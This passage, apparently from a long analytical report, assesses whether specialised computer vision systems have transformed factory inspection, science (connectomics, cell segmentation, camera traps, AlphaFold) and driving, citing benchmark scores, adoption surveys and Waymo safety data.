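MVTec's researchers therefore built a harder benchmark. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents eight inspection tasks with more than 8,000 pictures. The items include transparent vials, heaps of rice and reflective cans, each photographed under at least four kinds of lighting. None of the leading methods they tested averaged above 60% at marking where the defects were.

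In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), two students at the University of Ljubljana, tested one method on both benchmarks. The method uses a network that tries to rebuild each picture from its normal content and flags whatever it cannot rebuild. Its AUROC was 0.997 on MVTec AD but 0.634 on MVTec AD 2. They ran the second test only once, with one network for all eight products, and shrank every picture to 392 pixels a side, so current technology can do better than 0.634.

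SuperADD, a stronger system, uses a frozen DINOv3 network and examines large pictures in overlapping tiles. The scores below are F1 scores for individual pixels, which combine precision and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 100. "Changed lighting" means a mixture of the lighting in the training pictures and lighting that was not in them.

| Product | What makes it difficult | PatchCore | SuperADD | SuperADD, changed lighting |
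|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | Good cloth varies a great deal | 11.5 | 88.5 | 86.1 |
| Rice | Overlapping grains, tiny specks of plastic | 3.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Walnuts | Overlapping items | 1.2 | 70.9 | 68.8 |
| Fruit jelly | Transparent, uneven contents | 8.7 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| Vial | Transparent, liquid bends the light | 2.3 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Sheet metal | Mirror-like reflections, thin scratches | 1.8 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
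| Wall plugs | Overlapping items, missing pieces | 0.0 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Can | Reflective, defects barely visible to people | 0.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 3.7 | 57.4 | 54.4 |

The best average in the previous year's contest on this benchmark was 53.8, so progress is fairly quick. A pixel score is also stricter than many factories need, since a line that only rejects bad parts does not have to locate exactly where a scratch ends.

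PatchCore finds defects better than its F1 score suggests. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 3.7 for PatchCore and 15.4 for a rival method, EfficientAD. On a measure that does not depend on a single threshold, PatchCore came close to EfficientAD, with 53.8 against 58.7. Much of its failure therefore probably came from a badly placed threshold, the same problem X-ray networks had when they moved between hospitals.

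Changed lighting explains only part of the fall in scores. SuperADD's score fell by 3 points when the lighting changed, though that of an older method, MSFlow, dropped from 21.8 to 9.0. Most of the difficulty was present even under familiar lighting, and it has several causes.

The old benchmark's pictures were too tidy, with each object neatly placed against a plain background. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) pasted random textures behind the same objects and changed nothing else. Popular methods scored 1.7 to 16 percentage points lower on the altered pictures.

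Small defects are also harder to detect. Even on the old benchmark, Liang and Osorio Rivera's network missed about a third of the 250 smallest defects at a typical threshold. In the new benchmark, some specks of plastic in the rice cover less than 0.1% of the picture, and shrinking the picture can erase them.

Finally, normal items in the new benchmark vary more, so it is harder to tell an unusual item from a faulty one. Zhang and colleagues' method raised false alarms over air bubbles and bright reflections, and it failed to detect missing pieces. Roming and colleagues had the same trouble with broken wall plugs and empty vials.

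### What a factory gets out of it

Figures on what an inspection system replaced in a factory, and what it cost, seem to come only from companies that sell these systems. A fair account would need those figures from an independent source.

Valeo comes closest, because it uses inspection systems on its own products. Baitieva and colleagues give no costs or staff numbers, but they report how much inspection the software could take over. Because missing a bad part costs a manufacturer far more than rechecking a good one, they set each method's threshold to miss only 2% of bad parts, then measured the share of good parts the method could clear without a human check.

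On VAD, PatchCore cleared 16.5% of the good parts, and the best of eight methods cleared 27.6%. If 1,000 parts in 100,000 are defective, PatchCore would clear about 16,300 good parts and let 20 bad ones through, leaving more than 83,000 for people to inspect. PatchCore did much better on other products, clearing about two-thirds of the good parts in a set of painted metal components and in another set from industrial cameras. Across three data sets that included VAD, doubling the width and height of the pictures in pixels raised the average share of good parts PatchCore cleared from 41% to 60%.

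A 2% limit may be stricter than the standard human inspectors meet. Baitieva and colleagues cite research from 1983 in which inspectors missed up to a quarter of certain types of defect. A factory that accepted that miss rate from software could automate far more of its inspection, though its customers may not tolerate as many mistakes from software as from people.

Unstable conditions are a greater worry. When the team added noise, blur, shadows and similar disturbances to the pictures, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.744. Another method, RD4AD, fell from 0.907 to 0.486, no better than guessing. Scores fell less with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle in photographs of aero-engine blades, but they were lower to begin with.

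Speed is rarely the obstacle to using computer vision in manufacturing. On a modest data-centre chip, the network that Liang and Osorio Rivera tested took 40 milliseconds per picture, and a smaller version took 14 milliseconds with little loss of accuracy on the old benchmark. These times exclude preparing the picture and the result.

### How many manufacturers use it

In a 2018 US Census Bureau survey, about 2% of all firms were using or testing machine vision, the industry's name for computer vision in production, according to RTInsights' *Reality Check*. Manufacturing was the leading user, according to the bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020).

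A later survey covered about 28,500 factories, which the law required to answer. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 22.8% of American plants used any AI in 2021. That figure includes sales forecasting, maintenance scheduling and speech recognition as well as machine vision. Counting only specific technologies, as the 2018 survey did, gives 13%. Use was also shallow, averaging about 8% on a scale that accounts for how much of a plant's work relies on AI. Cost was the most common obstacle, mentioned by 43% of plant managers, and 28% had trouble finding a use for AI.

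More recent figures cover AI in general, so they are less informative about cameras. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of all businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. Manufacturers were below the national average, even though the survey now counts AI use in office work such as customer service and accounting (Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate*, 2026). The software vendor Digit Software concludes from the same survey that 87% of manufacturing facilities use no AI (*AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled*, 2026). This does not mean that use has fallen since 2021, because the current survey asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks, while the 2021 survey asked plant managers about six business functions and a list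 of technologies.

Statistics Canada still counts machine vision separately. In the second quarter of 2026, it found that 19.2% of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services, up from 12.2% a year earlier. Of those users, 4.6% used machine or computer vision, 14.0% used image or pattern recognition, and 34.5% used text analysis. Fewer than 1% of all Canadian businesses therefore reported using machine vision, and fewer than 3% reported using image or pattern recognition. These figures cover every industry, and the share among manufacturers is probably higher.

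Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2025) reports much wider use, with 42% of German industrial companies using AI in production for purposes that include monitoring machines and saving energy. Bitkom is a German trade association for the digital industry and its survey is not an official statistic, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

### Productivity fell before it rose

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to American manufacturers that adopted AI early. It looks within individual businesses for a productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Co-author Erik Brynjolfsson is known for this idea.

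The team used two datasets. One combines the 2021 survey with official records of each plant's output, workers and capital. The average plant in it had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. The researchers turned each business's answers into an index of AI use and measured effects per standard deviation of that index, roughly the difference between an average user and a fairly heavy one.

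| Comparison | Effect of one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, allowing for size, industry, management, other software and capital | 1.33% lower total factor productivity |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower performance |
| Plants in 2021 whose AI use depended on having AI expertise | About 44% lower total factor productivity |
| Younger plants, 2017 to 2021 | About 2% higher growth in labour productivity |

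The 44% estimate needs care. Well-run plants might both adopt AI and perform well for other reasons. To rule this out, the analysis compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. The second group used about 8% more AI. If AI expertise affects a plant's output only through its use of AI, the difference in output between the two groups can be used to estimate the effect of using it.

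That assumption is open to doubt, though it held up when the researchers tested it in several ways. The estimate also applies only to plants that adopted because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. Many of these were poorly digitised and had little good data to train on. For them, the estimated cost was about $11 million, roughly a year's profit for an average plant. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to the typical adopter, and different data and methods gave similar results.

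The losses appear to have come from reorganisation. Plants that took up AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut workers. Older plants did worst. Many dropped routines that let shop-floor workers review performance figures and know the production targets, and the researchers calculate that this alone could explain about half of their losses.

The later gains are real but less certain than the term "J-curve" suggests. Firms that used AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales and employment up to 2021, and heavier use was associated with 0.8% more jobs while the sector lost 1.5%. But the comparison includes only firms that survived, and the faster growth does not show when, or whether, the gains exceeded the earlier losses.

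None of these effects can be attributed to machine vision alone, because the index also covers forecasting, scheduling and driverless carts. All of the data predate the pretrained models that now make inspection cheaper to set up.

### How deep the change goes, and why small batches wait

Before deep learning, cameras with hand-written rules already inspected many production lines that run too fast for human inspectors, such as those that fill bottles or place electronic components. If these factories lost neural networks, they would reject more good parts, write more rules and hire some inspectors. Computer vision has therefore not yet reached the narrowly transformative level in manufacturing, even if losing the networks would be expensive for some firms.

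The limit is clearest in job shops, which make many different products to order in small batches. McElheran and colleagues note that machine vision will typically lack the data and repetition it needs there. In their sample, AI expertise led other plants to use more AI, but not job shops. The losses from AI were smallest in plants that make a few products in a continuous flow.

Cost is part of the reason, because short production runs rarely reach the scale at which a system becomes cheaper than people. Anomaly detection has lowered the cost. Zhang and colleagues' method keeps only 16 reference pictures for each product, and the 2026 contest that SuperADD entered required entrants to use the same settings for every product.

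A model still has to learn what each new product should look like. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a network trained on one collection of industrial products and applied it unchanged to two others, MVTec AD and VisA. Its AUROC was 0.692 on MVTec AD and 0.515 on VisA. After they trained about 5% of its weights on pictures of defect-free examples of the new products, the scores rose to 0.982 and 0.944. The training took little computing, but each change of product required new pictures.

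Small orders also contain too few defects to test a system properly. If a job shop makes 500 brackets and 1% are cracked, it has only five cracked brackets to test on. Even if the system catches all five, its true sensitivity could be as low as 48%. The shop would move on to another product before it saw enough cracks to measure sensitivity more precisely.

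## Have specialised vision systems sped up science?

In factories, vision systems mostly made existing inspection work cheaper. Research could gain more, because some measurements require so much visual inspection that nobody would attempt them by hand. The clearest example is connectomics, which maps every neuron in a piece of brain and the synapses through which neurons signal to each other. Neural networks now do most of the tracing, and the teams that build these maps have published unusually good records of how much work people still had to do.

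### Following a neuron through thousands of slices

Synapses are so small that researchers rely mainly on electron microscopes to map them. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the mouse map known as MICrONS. To make it, a machine cut about a cubic millimetre of brain into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. Five automated microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images. In each image, a neuron's branches appear as small patches outlined by dark membranes. To follow one branch, somebody has to find the matching patch in slice after slice, thousands of times.

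Biologists first traced neurons by hand. The fly geneticist Gerry Rubin recalls, in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, that the British laboratory he joined in 1971 had bought a giant computer to trace the nervous system of a worm with about 300 neurons. After two years his colleagues gave up on the computer, printed the images and circled the neurons with coloured markers. Mapping the worm took 16 years, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026).

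For the mouse map, software did the tracing in five steps:

1. Convolutional networks estimated how far each pixel had shifted from one slice to the next, so that the slices could be lined up despite cracks and folds.
2. Another convolutional network examined the aligned stack. For each pair of neighbouring points it estimated an affinity, a number that is high if both points lie in the same cell and low if a membrane separates them.
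3. Software grouped strongly linked points into small fragments.
4. It joined two touching fragments if the average affinity across their shared surface was high enough.
5. Further software located the synapses and worked out which cell sends the signal at each one and which receives it.

In symbols, the software joins fragments *A* and *B* if

$$\frac{1}{|E_{AB}|}\sum_{e\,\in\,E_{AB}} a_e \;>\; \theta$$

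where *E_AB* is the set of neighbouring pairs of points with one point in each fragment, *a_e* is the affinity of a pair and *θ* is a threshold that the team chooses. Other projects trace differently. A flood-filling network, which Google developed, starts from a point inside one cell and extends the filled region outwards until it meets the membrane on every side.

### Broken neurons and fused neurons

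Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error fuses parts of different neurons. Raising the threshold *θ* produces more splits and fewer merges. Merges take people longer to repair, so teams usually set their software to err towards splits, as Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autoproof*.

Even a low error rate adds up, because axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals, are long and thin. The software behind one map of human cortex broke axons about 65 times per millimetre, and *RoboEM*, a network that steers along a fibre, cut this to 28. At that rate, the software would split the longest axon of an excitatory neuron in the mouse map, which measures 18.9 millimetres, into more than 500 pieces. The two data sets differ, but this is in line with Bae and colleagues' finding that a mouse axon needed between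 100 and 1,000 corrections. Dendrites, the thicker branches that receive signals, were much easier to trace, and the software assigned incoming synapses to the right cell 99% of the time.

Merge errors are rarer but can produce false discoveries. In the mouse data, the software initially fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes a search for pairs of excitatory neurons that share four or more synapses, a sign of an unusually strong connection. The uncorrected map contained more than 10,000 such pairs, about 97% of which resulted from merge errors.

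### How much work was left for people

The best-known complete map is FlyWire, which covers the brain of one adult female fruit fly. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) estimate that the map took around 33 person-years of manual correction, or proofreading. Fly laboratories around the world did much of the early work on the neurons that interested them, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge corrected most of the rest with help from volunteers.

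| | Fruit fly (FlyWire) | Mouse cortex (MICrONS) |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Whole brain | About a cubic millimetre |
| Neurons traced separately | 139,255 | 84,035 |
| Synapses | 54.5 million between these neurons | 524 million detected |
| Corrections | About 3 million | 1,046,656 by September 2024 |
| Neurons with corrected axons | Nearly all | 1,433 |
| Human correction work | About 33 person-years | Roughly 10 to 45 person-years |

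The last figure for the mouse is an illustrative calculation. Software made more than 164,000 of the corrections, leaving about 880,000 for people. Bae and colleagues say that a full-time proofreader extending axons makes 400 to 600 corrections a week. At that rate, the remaining corrections would take one person 30 to 45 years. Other kinds of correction may be quicker. The FlyWire total implies about 1,800 a week, which would reduce the mouse figure to about 10 years.

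All this work corrected the axons of only 1.7% of the mouse neurons. The fly map is far more complete. When proofreaders rechecked 826 of its neurons, the old and new versions agreed almost perfectly, with an average F1 score of 99.2% by volume. But fewer than half of the receiving ends of synapses belong to a corrected neuron, because many sit on tiny twigs that nobody has reattached. The software also detects some synapses that do not exist, so Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses.

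The speed-up is still very large. The FlyWire team traced about 4,200 neurons per person-year of correction, while the whole worm team averaged about 19 neurons a year. Better microscopes and computers account for some of the difference, and the fly figure excludes time spent on imaging and software. Even so, tracing 139,255 neurons by hand would not have been feasible.

### Can networks correct their own mistakes?

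Correction is now the most expensive part of making a map. A second fly map covers a male's brain and nerve cord and has about 166,000 neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* puts the work of correcting it at 44 person-years, spread over 29 experts and three years.

Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network to do part of the proofreaders' work, using proofreaders' decisions from the male fly as labelled examples. Proofreaders routinely accept or reject joins suggested by the tracing software, and only about 200 in every 1,000 suggestions are right. The team trained the network on 40,000 of these decisions and tested it on 20,000 others. At one setting, it picks out about 200 of every 1,000 suggestions, of which 180 are right. People who check only those 200 do a fifth of the work and miss 20 of the 200 good joins.

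A harder task is finding where a loose fragment belongs when the software suggests no join. Huang and colleagues ran their network on about a million fragments that nobody had examined, and accepted 200,000 of its joins without checking each one. They expected fewer than 3% of these joins, or 6,000, to be wrong. A proofreader gets through about 200 such fragments a day, so the network saved about four person-years of work. But the share of synapses with an identified neuron on both sides rose by only 1.3 percentage points, because each remaining fragment carries few synapses.

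In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions on tissue from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies. A single vision transformer trained on them matched human accuracy at fixing splits and recognising merges. The method in *Probe-EM* (2026) needs no training and cut manual correction time by a third on one data set.

Specialised networks are still less accurate on new kinds of tissue. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, trained several networks on mouse and fly images and then tested them on human and zebrafish images. A good specialised network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, judged possible merge errors with 86% accuracy in mice and 80% in flies, but only 67% in humans, where guessing would give 50%. General-purpose models with no extra training on the task did worse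 than the specialised networks on familiar tissue.

The next goal for many in the field is a whole mouse brain, which is about a thousand times larger than a fly's. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a rival method, estimates that imaging one would cost about $300 million and correcting the tracing $7 billion to $21 billion. Newer software should reduce the cost of correction. Januszewski and Rieger trained Google's latest tracing system partly on artificial neuron shapes, which lowered its error rate by 4.4%, and they calculate that this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the work falls in proportion to the errors, that implies a total of about 3,600 person-years, or ten years' work for 360 people. Multiplying the male fly's 44 person-years by a thousand gives 44,000, so the newer system may have cut the work by a factor of about 12.

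Another way to save work is to stop correcting earlier. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple measures of the whole network of connections settle predictably as corrections accumulate. A team could use these measures to judge when more corrections would no longer change its conclusions.

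Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would not explain how the brain works. FlyWire covers one animal and leaves out electrical synapses, which its images could not resolve. It suggests how signals might travel from the eyes to the muscles, but researchers still have to test each suggestion in living flies. The MICrONS team partly addressed this problem by recording about 75,900 neurons in a mouse as it watched videos, before cutting up the tissue. They matched cells in the recordings to cells in the map and showed that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other across several areas and layers of the visual cortex. The matching also took human effort, with experts pairing more than 15,000 cells by hand.

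Connectomics passes the switching-off test better than breast screening does. Without neural networks, the existing maps would remain, but nobody could make another of a similar size. But the effect is confined to a small field and is not yet a narrowly transformative change in science.

### Cells under a microscope and animals in the wild

Biologists often need the outline of every cell in a microscope image, for example to see whether a drug makes cells shrink. Drawing the outlines by hand is slow, and two people drawing the same cells disagree about some of them. Cellpose, a family of specialised networks that Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and their colleagues began in 2020, draws them automatically. Users can fine-tune it for an unusual kind of cell. In tests that Pachitariu and Stringer published in 2022, fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 hand-drawn cells was enough to nearly match networks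 trained on up to 200,000. When people corrected the network's outlines instead of drawing from scratch, they needed only 100 to 200 cells.

The 2025 version, Cellpose-SAM, starts from the pretrained network inside Segment Anything, a predecessor of SAM 3. Pachitariu, Rariden and Stringer report that it agrees with a human annotator better than a second human does. They estimate that a consensus of several annotators would make about half as many errors as one person, and Cellpose-SAM comes close to that level. Outlining cells is therefore no longer the slow part of many studies. Researchers still have to prepare the samples and decide which differences between cells are meaningful, and neither is a vision task.

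Ecologists also have large numbers of images to sort. A camera trap takes a picture whenever something warm moves in front of it, and a large project can collect millions. In 2018 Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained networks on 3.2 million pictures from the Serengeti, covering 48 species. Volunteers had labelled these pictures with 96.6% accuracy. The system left low-confidence pictures to people and matched the volunteers' accuracy on the other 99.3%. This saved more than 17,000 hours of work, or over eight years full-time for one person.

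The pictures came from one project, though, and networks recognise backgrounds as well as animals. Tabak and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 3 million pictures. It reached 98% accuracy on American wildlife but 82% on pictures from Canada. An ecologist who sets up cameras in a new forest therefore still has to label some local pictures, at least to check how accurate the system is there. Rare species are the hardest to recognise because few pictures of them exist, and they are often the ones conservationists most want to count.

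### AlphaFold and the experiments that continued

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, the best-known specialised system in science, does not use images. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape largely determines what a protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

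Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. These figures show how useful researchers find it, but not how much it has sped up their work.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) found that predictions had neither replaced experiments nor freed experimenters to work on harder proteins. The rate at which laboratories solve protein structures by experiment has hardly changed since 2021. According to NBER's summary of their work, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, there is little sign that experimenters moved towards the proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. Their rate of publication in the top general-interest journals was also stable.

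AlphaFold made one step of the experiment easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers shine X-rays through a crystal of the protein and record a pattern of spots. The spots give the strength of each scattered wave but not its timing, and researchers need both to calculate the protein's shape. They usually start from the known shape of a similar protein. For a protein with no solved relative, they can now start from an AlphaFold prediction instead. Among such proteins, the share of structures that researchers solved from a starting shape rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold, and by the end of the period more than half relied on AlphaFold's predictions. But researchers still have to produce the protein and get it to crystallise, which is probably why the total hardly changed.

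*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), an Innovation Growth Lab analysis that DeepMind cites, gives a more favourable picture. It compared researchers who use AlphaFold 2 with others. According to DeepMind, users submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, but the lab calls its findings "not conclusive". Both studies could be right. If users are a minority of structural biologists, or were already expanding their laboratories, they could submit many more structures while the total for the field stayed nearly flat.

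AlphaFold may also have changed who does the research. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that it benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, whose share of papers in top journals rose. Free predictions are most useful to groups that cannot afford the equipment to solve structures themselves. But a larger share for some researchers means a smaller share for others, so this finding is not evidence of faster discovery overall.

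### Where AlphaFold's drugs stand

The main practical hope for AlphaFold was that it would help develop medicines. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis set up within Google's parent company in 2021, builds on AlphaFold to design drugs. In 2024, Isomorphic and DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Isomorphic's newer software also estimates how tightly a compound will bind to its target, so that chemists can choose which compounds to make.

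On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion, bringing its total over three rounds to $7.7 billion. It reported positive results from preclinical work, the tests that come before any trial in people, and said it was moving its first programmes towards clinical trials. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, a profile from earlier in the year, noted that nobody had yet taken any of the company's drugs and that it expected to begin its first human trial by the end of 2026. Its drugs therefore have no record in patients five years after the company's launch.

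Other firms have been testing AI-designed drugs for longer. None of these drugs had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, and the FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027. But its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people dispute whether it counts as an AI discovery.

Clinical trials are now the slow step in drug development. About 70% of drugs pass from the first phase to the second, 33% from the second to the third, and 25% to 30% get through the third. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. The phases can take several years, mostly because patients have to take the drug and doctors have to wait for the results. Better drug design might raise the success rates, which would be very valuable, but only trials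 can show whether it does.

### Do scientists who use AI speed up science?

Individual cases may not be representative, and the broadest evidence comes from counting papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to identify research that used AI. Its F1 score against expert labels was 0.875, so it misclassified a minority of papers.

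Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But the range of topics under study shrank by about 5% where scientists adopted AI, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes what the team calls "lonely crowds", in which many papers cover a popular topic but few build on one another.

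The threefold difference does not show that AI triples a scientist's output, because people who adopt new methods early may be more ambitious, better funded or in larger teams, and would probably have published more in any case. The study also groups together every kind of AI, from the machine learning of the 1980s to chatbots, so it cannot isolate the effect of specialised systems, or of vision systems in particular.

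The narrowing of topics fits how specialised systems work, because they are most useful where large data sets already exist. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had solved by experiment and shared over decades. Researchers who want quick results therefore have a reason to choose questions that already have such a data set. The University of Chicago's summary suggests rewarding scientists who collect data in neglected areas. More data in those areas would allow specialised networks to be applied to new problems.

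In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth doubts that the speed of individual tasks was ever the main obstacle to scientific progress, and borrows a comparison between AI in science and extra motorway lanes in front of a tollbooth. The cases here support a milder version of his view. Networks did remove obstacles, above all in brain mapping, where the work would have been hopeless without them. But each time, progress was then limited by a step the network could not do, whether correcting the map, growing the crystal or waiting for the patients. The results of economists' models of AI-assisted research depend heavily on how many such steps remain. General-purpose agents, which have begun to make discoveries themselves, may take over some of them.

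## Has computer vision transformed driving, policing or war?

Driving, policing and war are where vision systems are most likely to have been narrowly transformative, meaning that they caused practically irreversible change. To count here, the change must also come from the vision networks themselves, because cheap cameras and remote-controlled drones would have altered policing and war even without deep learning.

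### How specialised is a driverless car?

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its software is specialised for driving but relies on more than cameras. The cars also use radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and detailed maps that the company prepares in advance.

The industry's early software used many small networks, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this approach became impossible to maintain at scale and that a few large networks trained for driving work better. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the parts fit together:

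1. A fast network merges the camera, radar and lidar data and works out what is around the car.
2. A slower network interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the lane may be clear, but this network can prompt the taxi to turn round.
3. Another network predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.
4. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it.

The slower network was trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then fine-tuned on driving, so the car is not purely an example of progress without general-purpose models. But Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, three years before Gemini existed, so driverless taxis don't require a general-purpose model. Such a model may matter more for handling the rare scenes that now limit the service.

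### Rides, jobs and crashes

In October 2026 Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas and aimed to reach a million by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. Weekly rides had grown tenfold from May 2024 to March 2026, when they reached 500,000 (Liberal.gr's *Waymo*), so growth seems to have slowed sharply since. Uber's customers take more than a million rides an hour worldwide, so Uber matches Waymo's weekly total in about half an hour.

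Waymo has so far affected few of the jobs that self-driving vehicles could affect. In *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a US Commerce Department report, Beede, Powers and Ingram counted 3.8 million Americans who drove for a living in 2015 and another 11.7 million whose work involved a lot of driving. If a full-time taxi driver completes two rides an hour, Waymo's rides would take about 6,000 drivers, or less than 0.2% of the 3.8 million. Most of the other drivers in that group drive lorries, buses and delivery vans.

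The evidence on safety is stronger. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crash rate with that of human drivers, using a method from a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's crash data come from reports that operators must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates.

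The researchers then make two corrections. They raise the human injury rate because drivers never report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. They also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. Waymo reports these results:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
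| Any reported injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Any reported injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Another objection to this comparison is that average drivers include drunk people and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo.

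Research from outside the company found a smaller advantage on a broader measure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a finding from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Jang's own analysis compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars from several operators have with those of human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, about one driverless car hit the vehicle in front for every eight that were hit from behind. Among human drivers the two are equally common. Waymo's figures fit this pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at intersections but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions, which careful driving cannot always prevent.

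Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three over the distance Waymo has driven. The human figures used for comparison also leave out freeways, where Waymo has recently had the most trouble.

### Why driverless taxis spread slowly

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three taxis had driven into a closed construction area, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May because of similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. After the ban it stopped freeway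 service in other states too.

A software update also failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing lights. NHTSA is investigating the violations, and The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that most of them happened after Waymo said it had applied the update.

These failures are compatible with a low injury rate. Neither Waymo nor the regulator reported any injuries in the construction zone on Route 101. But road works and officers directing traffic differ every time, and training on ordinary traffic includes few examples of them. This is a form of distribution shift, so a low average injury rate does not show that the cars are ready for a new road or city. Waymo enters each city in stages, starting with closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) notes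 in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

The service also still needs people and money. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the state regulator's data for the third quarter of 2026. Remote staff helped the cars about four times per hundred rides, and the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in that quarter on revenue of $372 million, though some of the loss came from the division's other businesses.

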